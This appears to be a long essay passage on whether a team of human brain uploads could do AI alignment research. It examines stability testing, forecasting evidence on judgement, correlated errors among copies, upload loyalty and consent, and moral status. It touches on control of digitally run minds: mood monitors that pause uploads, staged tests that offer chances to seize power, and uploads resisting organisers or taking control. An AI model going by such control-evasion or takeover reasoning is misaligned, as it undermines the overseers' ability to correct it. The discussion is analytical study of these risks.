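
An error in the model would be worse than a drug in some respects. A drug wears off when a person stops taking it, and people can often tell that they have taken something, whereas an error would stay until someone found it. Every copy would also have the error, so if it made them slightly overconfident, they would have no unaffected colleague to compare themselves with.

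A more general argument is that brains are robust only to the kinds of trouble evolution prepared them for. An animal's brain has to keep working through ageing, hunger, minor bleeding and a change of habitat, so natural selection favoured brains that could. No animal ever had one type of receptor strengthened by exactly 3 per cent throughout its brain while everything else stayed the same. Software makes thousands of such changes easy, and some might push the model into states no living brain could reach. The argument's supporters point out that a couple of pills or a very small tumour might have ended Gandhi's commitment to non-violence.

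People's ability to withstand familiar changes doesn't show that they could withstand unfamiliar ones, but the argument exaggerates how fragile they are. Brains have always had to cope with fevers, changing hormones and poisonous plants, which disturb many chemicals at once. Millions of people take antidepressants and remain recognisably themselves, with the same friends, jobs and convictions. Small errors in an emulation may often do little harm, but it is difficult to tell in advance which ones will be harmful.

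### What testing can promise

Defenders of uploading can reasonably reply that software can be tested in ways a brain cannot. A psychiatrist who prescribes a drug never sees how the same patient would have fared without it. An upload's makers could save a copy, change one setting, and run the altered and unaltered versions side by side through the same week. They could compare what the two remember, how well they reason and how they treat their colleagues. If the change did harm, the makers could go back to the saved version.

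An upload's makers could also measure much more than psychologists can. Basner and colleagues had to rely largely on what six men were willing to say about themselves. The makers could record every neuron, and stress hormones if the model included them, so an upload would find it harder to hide its distress. With enough of these tests, they might well produce an upload calmer than any Antarctic crew.

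They would find it much harder to show that it would stay calm. When testers see no failures in n independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about

3 / n

Showing that the yearly risk of breakdown is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years of experience without a breakdown. At $70 million a year, the current estimate for an upload at five times human speed, that would cost $2.1 trillion. Cheaper computers would reduce the cost, but the trials also have to be independent. Copies that start from the same state in the same surroundings will tend to react in the same way, so running 30,000 of them through the same quiet year would mostly show that this person can live through that year without a breakdown.

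Running extra copies would not reveal slow changes any sooner. If an altered upload became withdrawn only after thirty subjective years, its makers would find out after six calendar years. They could then restore the saved version but could not undo the effects of advice that people outside had already followed.

The organisers could choose a measurement, such as activity in the circuits that produce fear, and have the computer pause any upload whose reading went above a limit. If the program worked, no upload would panic for long, by that measure. But this would guarantee only a low reading, and an upload with a low reading could still be bitter, deluded or indifferent. The computer would also pause an upload that was frightened for a good reason, perhaps because it had just found a fatal flaw in the team's design for a safe AGI.

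## Guaranteed rationality: evidence from forecasting teams and copied judges

A calm upload can still be wrong, and the organisers want a team they can trust on questions that outsiders can't easily check, such as whether an AGI design is safe. Christiano and Dai can specify deliberators with ideal conditions for thinking, but a real team would have to show that it thinks well.

Rationality here means that uploads can form accurate beliefs, notice their own mistakes, and choose well when years will pass before anyone finds out whether they were right. Accurate beliefs include knowing how sure to be, so about 80 per cent of the things uploads call 80 per cent likely should turn out to be true.

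### Composed people who choose badly

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, helps connect emotions with decisions. Patients with damage there keep average intelligence and memory but make poor decisions in daily life, according to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues devised a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, to study this impairment. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks without knowing how the decks differ.

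| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in each ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | $250 down |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | $250 down |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | $250 up |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | $250 up |

*Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* recounts that healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. The researchers also measured tiny changes in sweating. Healthy players began to react before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients reacted to wins and losses, but *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* notes that they never developed this advance reaction. Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis explains this by proposing that the body learns to react to a bad option and steers people away from it before they can say what is wrong. If so,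 the patients kept choosing bad decks partly because they lacked this reaction.

Maia and McClelland (2005) disputed this. The year before, they had repeated part of the experiment with healthy people. They got the original results when they asked the original questions about the decks, but more detailed questions revealed that most players knew a good deal about the decks, and earlier than the warning reactions had appeared in the original study. Ordinary conscious knowledge might therefore explain the good choices.

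Bechara (2005) replied for the original team that the new experiment had included no patients and had not measured sweating. Bechara welcomed one finding, that players reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* supports neither side, and finds that immediate wins and losses led even healthy players to make short-sighted choices. An upload could likewise fail to act on what it knows it should do.

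The order of the cards may also explain the patients' failure. Deck B pays $800 over its first eight cards before the first loss, so a player who is slow to give up an early favourite will do badly whatever they feel. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks' losses came sooner, and patients then chose about as well as healthy people. Dunn's review of the hypothesis notes that most of the evidence for it comes from this one game.

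The patients in these studies show that someone can be composed and intelligent but still judge risk poorly, so organisers cannot use an upload's mood as evidence of its judgement. The studies do not establish that calm causes bad decisions, partly because damage to a brain region may do much more than remove a feeling.

### How much judgement can improve

The best evidence on improving judgement comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research groups competed to estimate the chances of political and economic events, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily. Its thousands of volunteers answered nearly 500 questions and could change their estimates as news came in. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe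 the project in *Superforecasting* (2015).

The tournament used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is essentially

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The square makes confident mistakes expensive, and over many questions a forecaster gets the best score by stating exactly how sure they are.

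The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive training or not. About an hour of training, in skills such as checking how often similar events have happened before, improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent. Teams were 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone. After the first year, the project put its best 2 per cent of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together, and they became about 50 per cent more accurate. This last gain is harder to interpret because practice and the encouragement of being picked may have helped, as well as the new teammates.

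About 70 per cent of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, so an organiser who picked people by their record would mostly pick people who were skilled rather than lucky. But the other 30 per cent lost it, which is a high failure rate for a project that means to copy one person thousands of times.

### Questions without answers

Almost all of the tournament's questions concerned events between a month and a year ahead. Forecasters saw how accurate they had been, and researchers used the results to decide whom to promote. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance when the experts predicted about five years ahead.

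Running an upload faster makes this worse, because questions about the outside world still take just as long to settle. If a question takes six months to settle, an upload running a thousand times faster could do 500 years of thinking between corrections.

Forecasters also answered questions that other people had written, with clear rules for settling them, and they usually had some comparable past cases to consult. In alignment research, much of the difficulty is finding the right question, and nobody can look up how often a system more capable than its makers has stayed under their control. Forecasters are also scored on their average, so an excellent one can still get many individual questions wrong, but a team might approve only one AGI design, and a mistake about that one could be fatal.

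Some alignment work gets quick feedback. A computer can check a proof, and an experiment on a small model may take an afternoon. The organisers could train and select uploads on such work, but AI is already good at it, so they would need uploads mainly for judgements that proofs and experiments can't settle.

Shulman's method of testing one fresh copy after another could measure judgement better than any tournament. An upload restored from an old saved state doesn't know what scientists have discovered since, so organisers could give it the evidence researchers had at the time, ask which of several approaches would work, and compare its answer with what worked. They would learn a lot about its research judgement from a few hundred cases, at least in fields where the answers are now known.

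### Eleven judges and eleven copies

Groups can be more reliable than their members. Suppose eleven people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least six of them are, and the chance of that is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11 ≈ 0.75

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from eleven. If the eleven are copies who share every error, they all give the same answer, and the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, exactly like one copy.

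Real copies would fall somewhere in between. Suppose that on half of the questions they all make the same judgement, and on the other half they judge independently. With eleven copies the majority is then right

(0.5 × 0.60) + (0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.68

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Errors shared on half the questions | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% | 60% |
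| 101 | 98% | 79% | 60% |

The middle column never passes 80 per cent, however many copies the organisers add. Going from 11 copies to 101 raises it by 11 percentage points, and each of those extra copies needs 20,000 chips.

A shared blind spot can do more damage than these averages suggest. A person might be right 70 per cent of the time on four-fifths of questions, but only 20 per cent of the time on the rest, because those questions involve a mistaken assumption. Overall, this person is right 60 per cent of the time. If eleven copies vote, and differ only by chance, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time on the ordinary questions but only about 1 per cent of the time on the others, because voting removes nearly all the lucky answers. The organisers would see a team with an excellent record, but its members would also agree firmly when they were wrong.

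Copies would make at least some different mistakes, because two copies may read the evidence in a different order or think of different examples. But if the program involves no randomness and the copies receive exactly the same inputs, they will all give the same answer, and eleven copies will be no more accurate than one. The closest human evidence comes from Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, who in 2008 asked 428 people factual questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and had them guess again either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy. An immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking somebody else, and one made three weeks later gave about a third.

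A restarted upload can't remember its first answer, so it might do as well as the people who waited, or somewhat better. But it would still have the same education, favourite theories and gaps in its knowledge.

Agreement between copies is also weaker evidence than agreement between people. Suppose three advisers start out undecided, and each then sees a separate piece of evidence that would justify 70 per cent confidence on its own. Together they should be much surer. The odds multiply:

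(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, or about 93 per cent

The Good Judgment Project pushed its forecasters' average away from 50 per cent, on the grounds that each of them knew something the others did not. If three copies of one mind read the same report and each estimates 70 per cent, their combined estimate should stay at 70 per cent, because they all have the same information. An organiser who treated them as three independent sources would become far too confident.

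### What a varied group would need

Uploading different people would remedy this only to the extent that they think differently, and selecting them for one quality tends to make them alike in others. For example, if philosophically able people are unusually likely to be atheists, a team chosen for philosophical ability will contain few believers, even if no one intended that.

A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* makes a similar complaint about alignment research, estimating that only 10 to 20 people have tried original approaches and that many of them share the same basic picture of the problem. Physicists in the late nineteenth century were so committed to absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity but never gave up the old notions of space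 and time, even after Einstein had. A thousand copies of Lorentz would have started with the same notions, and might have kept working on the ether.

The commenter's conclusion is hopeful, since slow progress by a few similar people is weak evidence of what a more varied group could do. But a varied group would be expensive for the organisers. On the 2026 memo's figures, enough microscopes to scan one brain in a year would cost about $4 billion. Scanning eleven different people would take eleven years on those machines, or one year with $44 billion worth of machines. Each person would also need separate testing for steadiness and loyalty. The evidence from confined crews favoured finding one exceptionally steady person and copying them, which is the worst arrangement for catching mistakes.

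Different people can also talk each other into the same opinion. Members should write down their judgements before they hear anyone else's, and some should be assigned to argue against whatever the rest believe. Restarting an emulation from a copy saved before the discussion would also help, because that copy could assess the team's conclusion without having sat through the months of meetings that led to it. It would share the original person's blind spots, but not the ones the team had acquired.

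Critics outside the team would be even more independent, but if the team ran at five times human speed, they would have only about ten weeks to review each year of its work. Leaving them out is also risky. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a small group working in secret probably won't understand enough to solve alignment, because the problem is too hard for a few people on their own.

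### A hundred years of ordinary researchers

Even a varied and well-run team might not be good enough. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one person thought that a community of unenhanced alignment researchers could probably solve the alignment problem in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Another predicted that they would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end of that time.

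Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, holds a similar view of research in general. In a remark quoted under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he doubts that the present civilisation would solve alignment in 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. He thinks the answer may still be simple. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that really work, and supposes that people today could probably use it. Without such a record of which ideas had worked, the uploads would have to pick them out from the many that merely sound right.

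A little arithmetic shows why this is hard. Suppose that one in 20 promising designs is really safe, and that the team's review passes 95 per cent of safe designs and 20 per cent of unsafe ones (all invented figures). Of the designs that pass, the share that are safe is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.20

Four out of five approved designs would be unsafe. An extra century would change this only if the team used it to improve the review, rather than to propose designs until one passed. A second review with the same error rates but independent mistakes would raise the share of approved designs that are safe from 20 to 54 per cent, and a third would raise it to 85 per cent. Extra reviews by copies with the same blind spots would leave it at 20 per cent.

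People who doubted the prediction asked whether it also covered the most careful tenth of alignment researchers, or a team made up only of copies of Yudkowsky, and whether being able to choose the members would matter. The forecasting results suggest that it would, but nobody can say how much for questions of this kind. A commenter on the MIRI update thought the field had hardly tried long, intensive training, although people routinely spend five or six years on two university degrees. An upload running at five times human speed would complete six years of training in a little over 14 months of outside time.

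Nate Soares, also of MIRI, does not think the problem is extraordinarily hard technically. He compares it to mastering a scientific field, which people have done many times. He is pessimistic mainly because almost nobody works on the hard parts and AGI may not leave time for the usual mistakes. A team of uploads would address both worries directly, if it arrived soon enough. Commenters on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* disagree about what progress so far implies. One sees too few new results in the past ten years to feel good about having a hundred. Another thinks those ten years produced several plausible first steps towards a science of intelligence, and that a hundred years with the world's technology frozen might be enough.

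One of the doubters also asked how anybody could know today that most approaches will fail and yet expect researchers to go a hundred years without finding out. If the flaws are visible now, someone can point them out to the team. The pessimist could answer that you can see that a field rewards plausible work without being able to say which of its results are wrong. But that is a problem with incentives, which a team's organisers could change much more easily than human intelligence. Wei Dai noticed a related difficulty for Yudkowsky: if society can't tell good alignment work from bad, it can't tell that he is right about this either. Dai thinks MIRI was overconfident in 2011 about how quickly it could solve alignment, and is probably overconfident now about how hard it is.

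The prediction also assumes that somebody builds an AGI when the hundred years are over. If the team were free to report that it had no safe design, failure would waste a century rather than end the world. Early public-key cryptography gives some reason to worry about going ahead with a first design. By one account, all of the first systems deployed turned out to be breakable, although later ones grew out of them. An alignment method that was nearly right could be more dangerous than none, because it would encourage people to go ahead. The organisers would therefore have to reward the team for finding flaws at least as much as for finding answers, and be willing to accept "not yet" after spending tens of billions of dollars a year.

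The uploads would also have to persuade everyone else to accept their advice, and they might fail. Another commenter on the dialogue points out that people already have a completely effective safety strategy, not building AGI, and are not going to adopt it.

The commenter who predicted the non-solution still thought uploading could be useful for making people smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise favour enhancing human abilities first, possibly through uploading, and leaving alignment to the enhanced people. If they are right, the team needs to be better than its original members at telling true ideas from merely plausible ones, so Salamon's worry about editing brains applies again. The organisers would also have to judge the reasoning of minds more capable than their own.

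## Loyalty and consent: what copies would owe and be owed

A calm and rational upload could still work against the people who made it. The usual reason for expecting loyalty is that an upload wakes up with the same wishes as the person it came from. The 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* claims that a typical upload would care at least a little about its original, and that if it became the most powerful agent in the world, it would protect her and make sure its successors did too. The post also makes a more ambitious claim, that an upload could act almost entirely on the wishes its original had before the scan, even if she cared only about her own welfare. The author is confident of the first claim and thinks the second is roughly true of some people but not others.

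The author allows exceptions. Torture could turn almost any upload against its original, and so could running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. An upload would also drift from its original over time, so it would have to keep studying her to serve her well.

In a team of uploads, though, the scan has killed the original, so there is nobody left to protect or study. An upload's concern for itself wouldn't make it loyal to the organisers, who are other people, so they would have to rely on the volunteer's own commitment to the project. Even that commitment may come with personal wishes. The author, for example, wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems and would not be satisfied if somebody else solved them. An upload with a similar wish might resist if the organisers wanted to pause it and give its work to a better researcher.

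One commenter doubted that the loyalty would last, because people's values change a lot in ten years and a fast copy would soon diverge. The author answered that we usually endorse these changes. The commenter thought this was mostly an illusion, since we judge the changes by the values we ended up with. Organisers could partly test this by restarting an upload from an old saved state and asking what it thinks of its later self. The earlier version might reject a change for the better because it hasn't had the experiences that led to it, but if it were horrified, that would still be a useful warning.

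### Loyal to whom?

Copying a person's values faithfully helps others only if those values are good. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, argues that because humans are not aligned with each other, uploads would not be aligned with humans or with other uploads. A commenter on the 2025 post gave the example of a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on anyone else. The commenter also feared sincere people, such as ancestors who had religious freedom and left to build communities where nobody could disagree.

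The author would upload more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If a few turned out to be sociopaths, the rest would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. People can do this partly because no individual is much stronger than the rest, but an upload that controlled enough computers could outnumber its opponents with copies of itself.

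Another commenter thought that unequal power would lead to abuse. Someone with a private server could do anything to the uploads on it without anyone finding out. The commenter also expected governments to stop defending uploads' rights, because uploads on a server, unlike citizens of a democracy, could not rise up against their government as a last resort. The author hoped to become an early upload and help shape the rules, and expected people to put a huge effort into planning once uploading looked practical.

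Wei Dai worried about irreversible mistakes. He thought the first uploads might gain control of the future before they understood what they ought to want, and that some people might do terrible things with the resources of whole galaxies. He also asked why the first uploads would share their position by uploading anyone else. The author would choose them partly for their philosophical ability, but could not guarantee that they would share power. Dai would prefer to pause AI for decades and probably make humans more intelligent first. The author doubted that a pause could last that long, because computing keeps getting cheaper, which makes a ban harder to enforce.

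These answers mostly rely on the first uploads to behave well. They work better for a volunteer deciding whether to trust a copy of themselves than for everyone else. The author would probably agree, having said that there is no such thing as "human values" and that one can only align a system with a particular person.

### Hanson's economy of copies

Even if the first uploads are decent, competition may favour the ones with unusual values. In a 1994 article in the magazine Extropy, Robin Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. A lender offers to pay for a computer to run a copy of her, and the copy would repay the loan from its wages. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. Some uploads would keep accepting such offers until wages fell to the lowest level they could tolerate. Other lawyers would then have to accept the same wages or find different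 work.

Only a few uploads have to accept these terms for their copies to become the majority. Suppose, using invented figures, that only one of 1,000 uploads is willing to be copied on these terms. If the number of its copies doubles every month, they will outnumber everyone else after ten months and make up 99.9 per cent of the population after twenty. Hanson therefore expected the typical upload to be a capable person who would work for very little and who valued life even when it was hard. He expected uploads to keep any rest and comfort that improved their work enough to cover the cost, so they would not become as poor as possible.

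Attitudes to death would change in the same way. A copy might take on a risky venture, run out of money and lose the computer it runs on. Some uploads would see this as dying, while others would see it as no worse than forgetting a party because they had been drunk. The second group would accept more of these ventures, so Hanson expected their attitude to spread.

At today's estimated price of $40,000 an hour, hardly anyone could afford to hire an upload, so Hanson's economy would need far cheaper computers. But a single project could produce the same selection without a market. If its organisers make more copies of the uploads that complain least, the team will rarely complain. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that if employers want compliance, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass".

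Hanson assumed that scientists would learn to model small parts of the brain long before they understood how the whole brain is organised. Employers could then choose among existing people but not design better workers. His later book, *The Age of Em*, keeps this assumption. He conceded in the Extropy article that the era of uploads would end once someone could build human-level AI cheaply or redesign brains substantially.

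Critics doubt that brains would stay so hard to alter. One commenter on the 2025 post imagined a company that used only human uploads competing with another that gave its minds a working memory of a million items. The post's author replied that governments might ban reckless changes, or that uploads might find safe ways to improve themselves. Bostrom and Shulman point out that exact copies make experiments easy. An attacker could try one manipulation after another on copies of the same mind until something worked, then use it on every other copy.

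Hanson wrote that drugs or even torture, combined with repeated trials from the same starting point, might change an upload's values quickly, and that if this worked someone would probably do it. He did not recommend it, and thought people were varied enough for employers to find what they wanted without it. Even if the brain is too complex for engineers to make an upload cleverer, they may still be able to change its loyalties, because it is easier to damage a person's character by trial and error than to improve their intelligence.

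Hanson thought the best protection against a revolt was to let uploads live, work and trade among ordinary people. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he argued, but they have tall friends and would worry about which group might be next. Rebellions are more common among people who live apart from the rest of society, such as slaves, so he warned against treating uploads as property. A secret team of uploads in a sealed virtual world would live under almost exactly the conditions he advised against.

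### Whether an upload is conscious

What people owe an upload depends largely on whether it has experiences. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that a good enough upload would be conscious. He imagines engineers replacing a person's neurons one at a time with tiny computers that respond to inputs exactly as the neurons did, until the whole brain is artificial. The person behaves normally throughout and keeps saying that they are conscious.

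If a person's neurons were gradually replaced with artificial ones, their consciousness would have to disappear suddenly, fade gradually or stay. Chalmers thinks sudden disappearance is very unlikely, because replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would have to end a full inner life. If consciousness faded, the person might at some point see in black and white, yet describe a red sunset and sincerely believe that nothing had changed. He finds this implausible too, so he concludes that consciousness would probably stay. He thinks it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of.

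Some philosophers hold that only living things can be conscious. Chalmers names John Searle and Ned Block as sympathetic to this view. Its defenders can point out that many properties don't survive simulation. A simulated rainstorm, for example, is not wet. Chalmers replies that a simulated computer really does compute, and that consciousness is more like computing than like wetness. His opponents can also accept that consciousness would fade as artificial neurons replaced the old ones. If the artificial neurons produce the same speech, the person would go on describing a red sunset whatever they experienced, so the description is not evidence that they still see red.

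Chalmers's argument also requires perfect replacements. An upload shrunk by deleting weak synapses would not function exactly like the original brain. It might still be conscious, but the argument would not show that its experiences were the same.

People who make uploads will have to act without knowing who is right. Bradley and Saad suggest that it is reasonable to give an emulation at least a 50 per cent chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable to give it less than a 1 per cent chance of having interests comparable to an ordinary person's. Airlines and drinks companies are not allowed to expose their customers to a chance of grave harm anywhere near 1 per cent, so even that figure would call for a good deal of care.

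### Whether the volunteer survives

A conscious upload might still be someone other than the person who volunteered. Chalmers gives an argument for each side. The argument that it is someone else starts with a harmless scan that produces an upload of a man called Dave. The living Dave would naturally regard the upload as another person, with no claim to his home or friends. It is hard to see how destroying Dave's brain could then make the upload Dave.

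Suppose engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one step kills him, since the matter in our brains is continually replaced anyway. If he survives the slow version, he should also survive one that takes an hour or a second. Replacing the whole brain at once then seems to differ only in speed.

These arguments lead to opposite conclusions, so at least one contains a mistake. One could answer the first by saying that a harmless scan splits Dave, so that he survives as both people, and the second by saying that the intermediate stages matter, as when a ship remains the same ship if its owners replace the planks one by one. In the 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cited, answers about the destroy-and-copy machine varied with the respondents' theories of identity. Among those who thought identity depends on psychological continuity,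 67 per cent said the person survives and 22 per cent said the person dies. Among those who thought it depends on the living body or brain, 12 per cent chose survival and 70 per cent death.

Chalmers leans towards the view that a person would survive being uploaded, but he would hesitate before an upload that destroyed his brain. He would be happy to have his brain replaced gradually, but nobody is close to being able to do that. The plans for scanning a human brain all involve cutting it up.

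Organisers could explain all this to volunteers, who could then give informed consent to a procedure that may or may not kill them. Dying people have the least to lose, and Hanson thought that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, who are frozen after death in the hope of being revived. But a research team needs people at the height of their abilities, who would be risking the most. If the organisers wait until those people are old or ill, they may scan a brain that has already declined. Healthy people who volunteer may also have unusual views about death, which every copy would share.

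### Consent after the scan

An upload would remember agreeing to the plan, so it would have a stronger tie to the decision than a child has to a choice its parents made before it was born. But it may change its mind after a year of confinement, or after learning that its copies are regularly deleted. People can withdraw from medical research and resign from jobs, and Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not be made to work without it. On that principle, the volunteer's signature would allow the organisers to make the upload, but they would need the upload's own consent before putting it to work.

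Restarting makes the upload's answer easy to manipulate. If it agrees one time in ten, organisers can restart it after every refusal and expect a "yes" within about ten attempts. The upload would not remember having refused. For its consent to mean anything, the organisers would have to record every answer and let someone outside the project check the record.

The upload must also be able to leave. At $40,000 an hour, running one that had quit would cost about $350 million a year. Few projects would pay this, so an upload that resigned would probably be paused for an unknown length of time. Bostrom and Shulman compare waking as an emulation to waking from a coma, and a pause may do no harm in itself if someone eventually ends it. But the upload would have to trust strangers to restart it, and everyone it knew might be dead by then. These risks would put it under strong pressure to keep working.

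Deletion is more serious, at least for those who think it ends a life. At five times human speed, an upload that the organisers restarted after every eight subjective hours would go through 15 sessions in a calendar day. A team of 100 would go through about 550,000 in a year, each ending with a deletion. If each deletion had a 1 per cent chance of being as bad as killing a person, the expected harm would equal about 5,500 killings a year. An upload that thought of deletion as like forgetting a party would find this calculation absurd. But organisers would choose people who held this view, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

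Saving every copy's final state would make deletion less permanent. Bradley and Saad object that someone still has to decide when to save a state and ensure that nobody destroys it later. For existing AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman suggest spending perhaps 0.1 per cent of the running costs on storage, which for an upload would be about $350,000 a year. Storing hundreds of thousands of complete brains could cost far more. Bostrom and Shulman also mention a cheaper method, saving the starting state and all the system's inputs so that a computer could later repeat the session exactly.

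But recovering an upload this way would require the computer to run the upload's whole session again. Bostrom and Shulman think that running a conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, so if the session was miserable, the rerun would repeat the misery.

### Aligning an upload and treating it well

Bradley and Saad argue that making a mind safe tends to conflict with treating it well. Their example is Emma, an emulation that a company tests and alters until it considers her aligned. They describe ten ways this could wrong her, and the proposals for a team of uploads include something like each of them.

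| Possible wrong | Where it could arise in a team of uploads |
|---|---|
| Creation | Making an upload for its work while foreseeing the harm to it |
| Destruction | Deleting copies after tests and work sessions |
| Suffering | Running faulty early versions |
| Deception | Staging opportunities to steal or seize power |
| Brainwashing | Editing out fear or disloyal thoughts |
| Surveillance | Recording the activity of every neuron |
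| Exploitation | Offering no pay and no other employer |
| Confinement | Keeping the upload in a virtual world it cannot leave |
| Stunting | Preventing it from improving itself |
| Disenfranchisement | Giving it no say in the rules it lives under |

Emma's history is worse than a faithful upload's would be. Her makers blend the scans of thousands of brains into a mind that is at first incoherent, then spend millions of subjective years correcting it. An accurate upload of one decent person would not need that correction, because it would start with its own memories and values. The volunteer could also agree in advance to some items on the list, such as unannounced tests, much as people in drug trials agree not to know whether they are getting the drug. Bradley and Saad's argument therefore applies less strongly to an upload that works the first time.

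But the first human emulations are unlikely to work, and Schons expects their makers to pool data from many brains, as Emma's makers do. Hanson thought that most early emulations would probably go mad or attempt suicide, because the models would get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. They might be too confused to confirm or withdraw consent. If the scan has killed the volunteer, nobody else can speak for them with the same authority.

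Sandberg proposes that researchers assume an emulation may have any mental property the original animal had, and treat it accordingly. They would then have a duty to prevent suffering in emulated mice as well as people. They could switch off the circuits that produce pain, but Bradley and Saad warn that this could leave the emulation unable to function properly. The damaged brain might also suffer in ways that scientists did not recognise, and a company has more reason to remove the signs of suffering than the suffering itself. Stopping each early version after a few seconds would limit the harm, but slow faults in mood or learning would show only in versions that ran for months or years.

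Imposed calm raises the question of whether a mind's consent to a change counts if the change itself produced the consent. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Sun Probe approves of its mission because its makers designed it to want nothing more than to dive into the sun and send back data. Similarly, an upload that the organisers had made calm would probably approve of the change.

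Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. An unaltered copy could spend time with the calmed copy, see how it did its work and treated its friends, and decide whether it wanted to become like that. If the volunteer had also asked for the change before the scan, the unaltered copy's approval would be better evidence of consent than patients can give for most drugs. If it vetoed the change, the organisers would have to accept that and continue with an upload that could panic.

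The organisers might try to make up for any harm by giving uploads pleasant lives. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's reply that having helped a colleague get a large pay rise doesn't justify stealing $1,000 from her. A pleasant life for one copy also can't compensate another that the organisers have already deleted.

The organisers could also say that mistreating a few uploads is better than letting an unsafe AGI kill everyone. Bradley and Saad distrust this argument because people have often used the greater good to excuse atrocities against outsiders. The argument can also help create the emergency it describes, if every company mistreats its emulations for fear that a less ethical rival will finish first. Preventing human extinction is a much better reason than winning a market, and might justify a great deal. But the organisers would need good reason to think that the team would succeed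 and that no gentler plan would. Bradley and Saad leave open the possibility of ethical alignment, but they think developers should delay creating such minds until they know how to achieve it.

The problem of consent is hardest to avoid with the uploads a safety project would most want. Organisers trust an upload because it resembles a decent person, and a decent person objects to being deceived, confined indefinitely or forced to work. The closer the resemblance, the stronger the upload's claim to refuse. If the organisers edit out its ability to refuse, they can no longer assume that its other qualities are those of the person they chose. They could instead make something too unlike a person to have such a claim, but they would then lose the main reason to expect it to share human values.

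If only living things can be conscious, this conflict does not arise, because an upload could behave exactly like a trustworthy person without having interests of its own. The organisers would need to be extremely confident of that theory to rely on it. Otherwise they would need volunteers who kept consenting after the scan, and a plan that still worked if some withdrew their consent. An upload free to refuse would also be a more useful safety researcher, because it could decline to approve a design it thought was dangerous.
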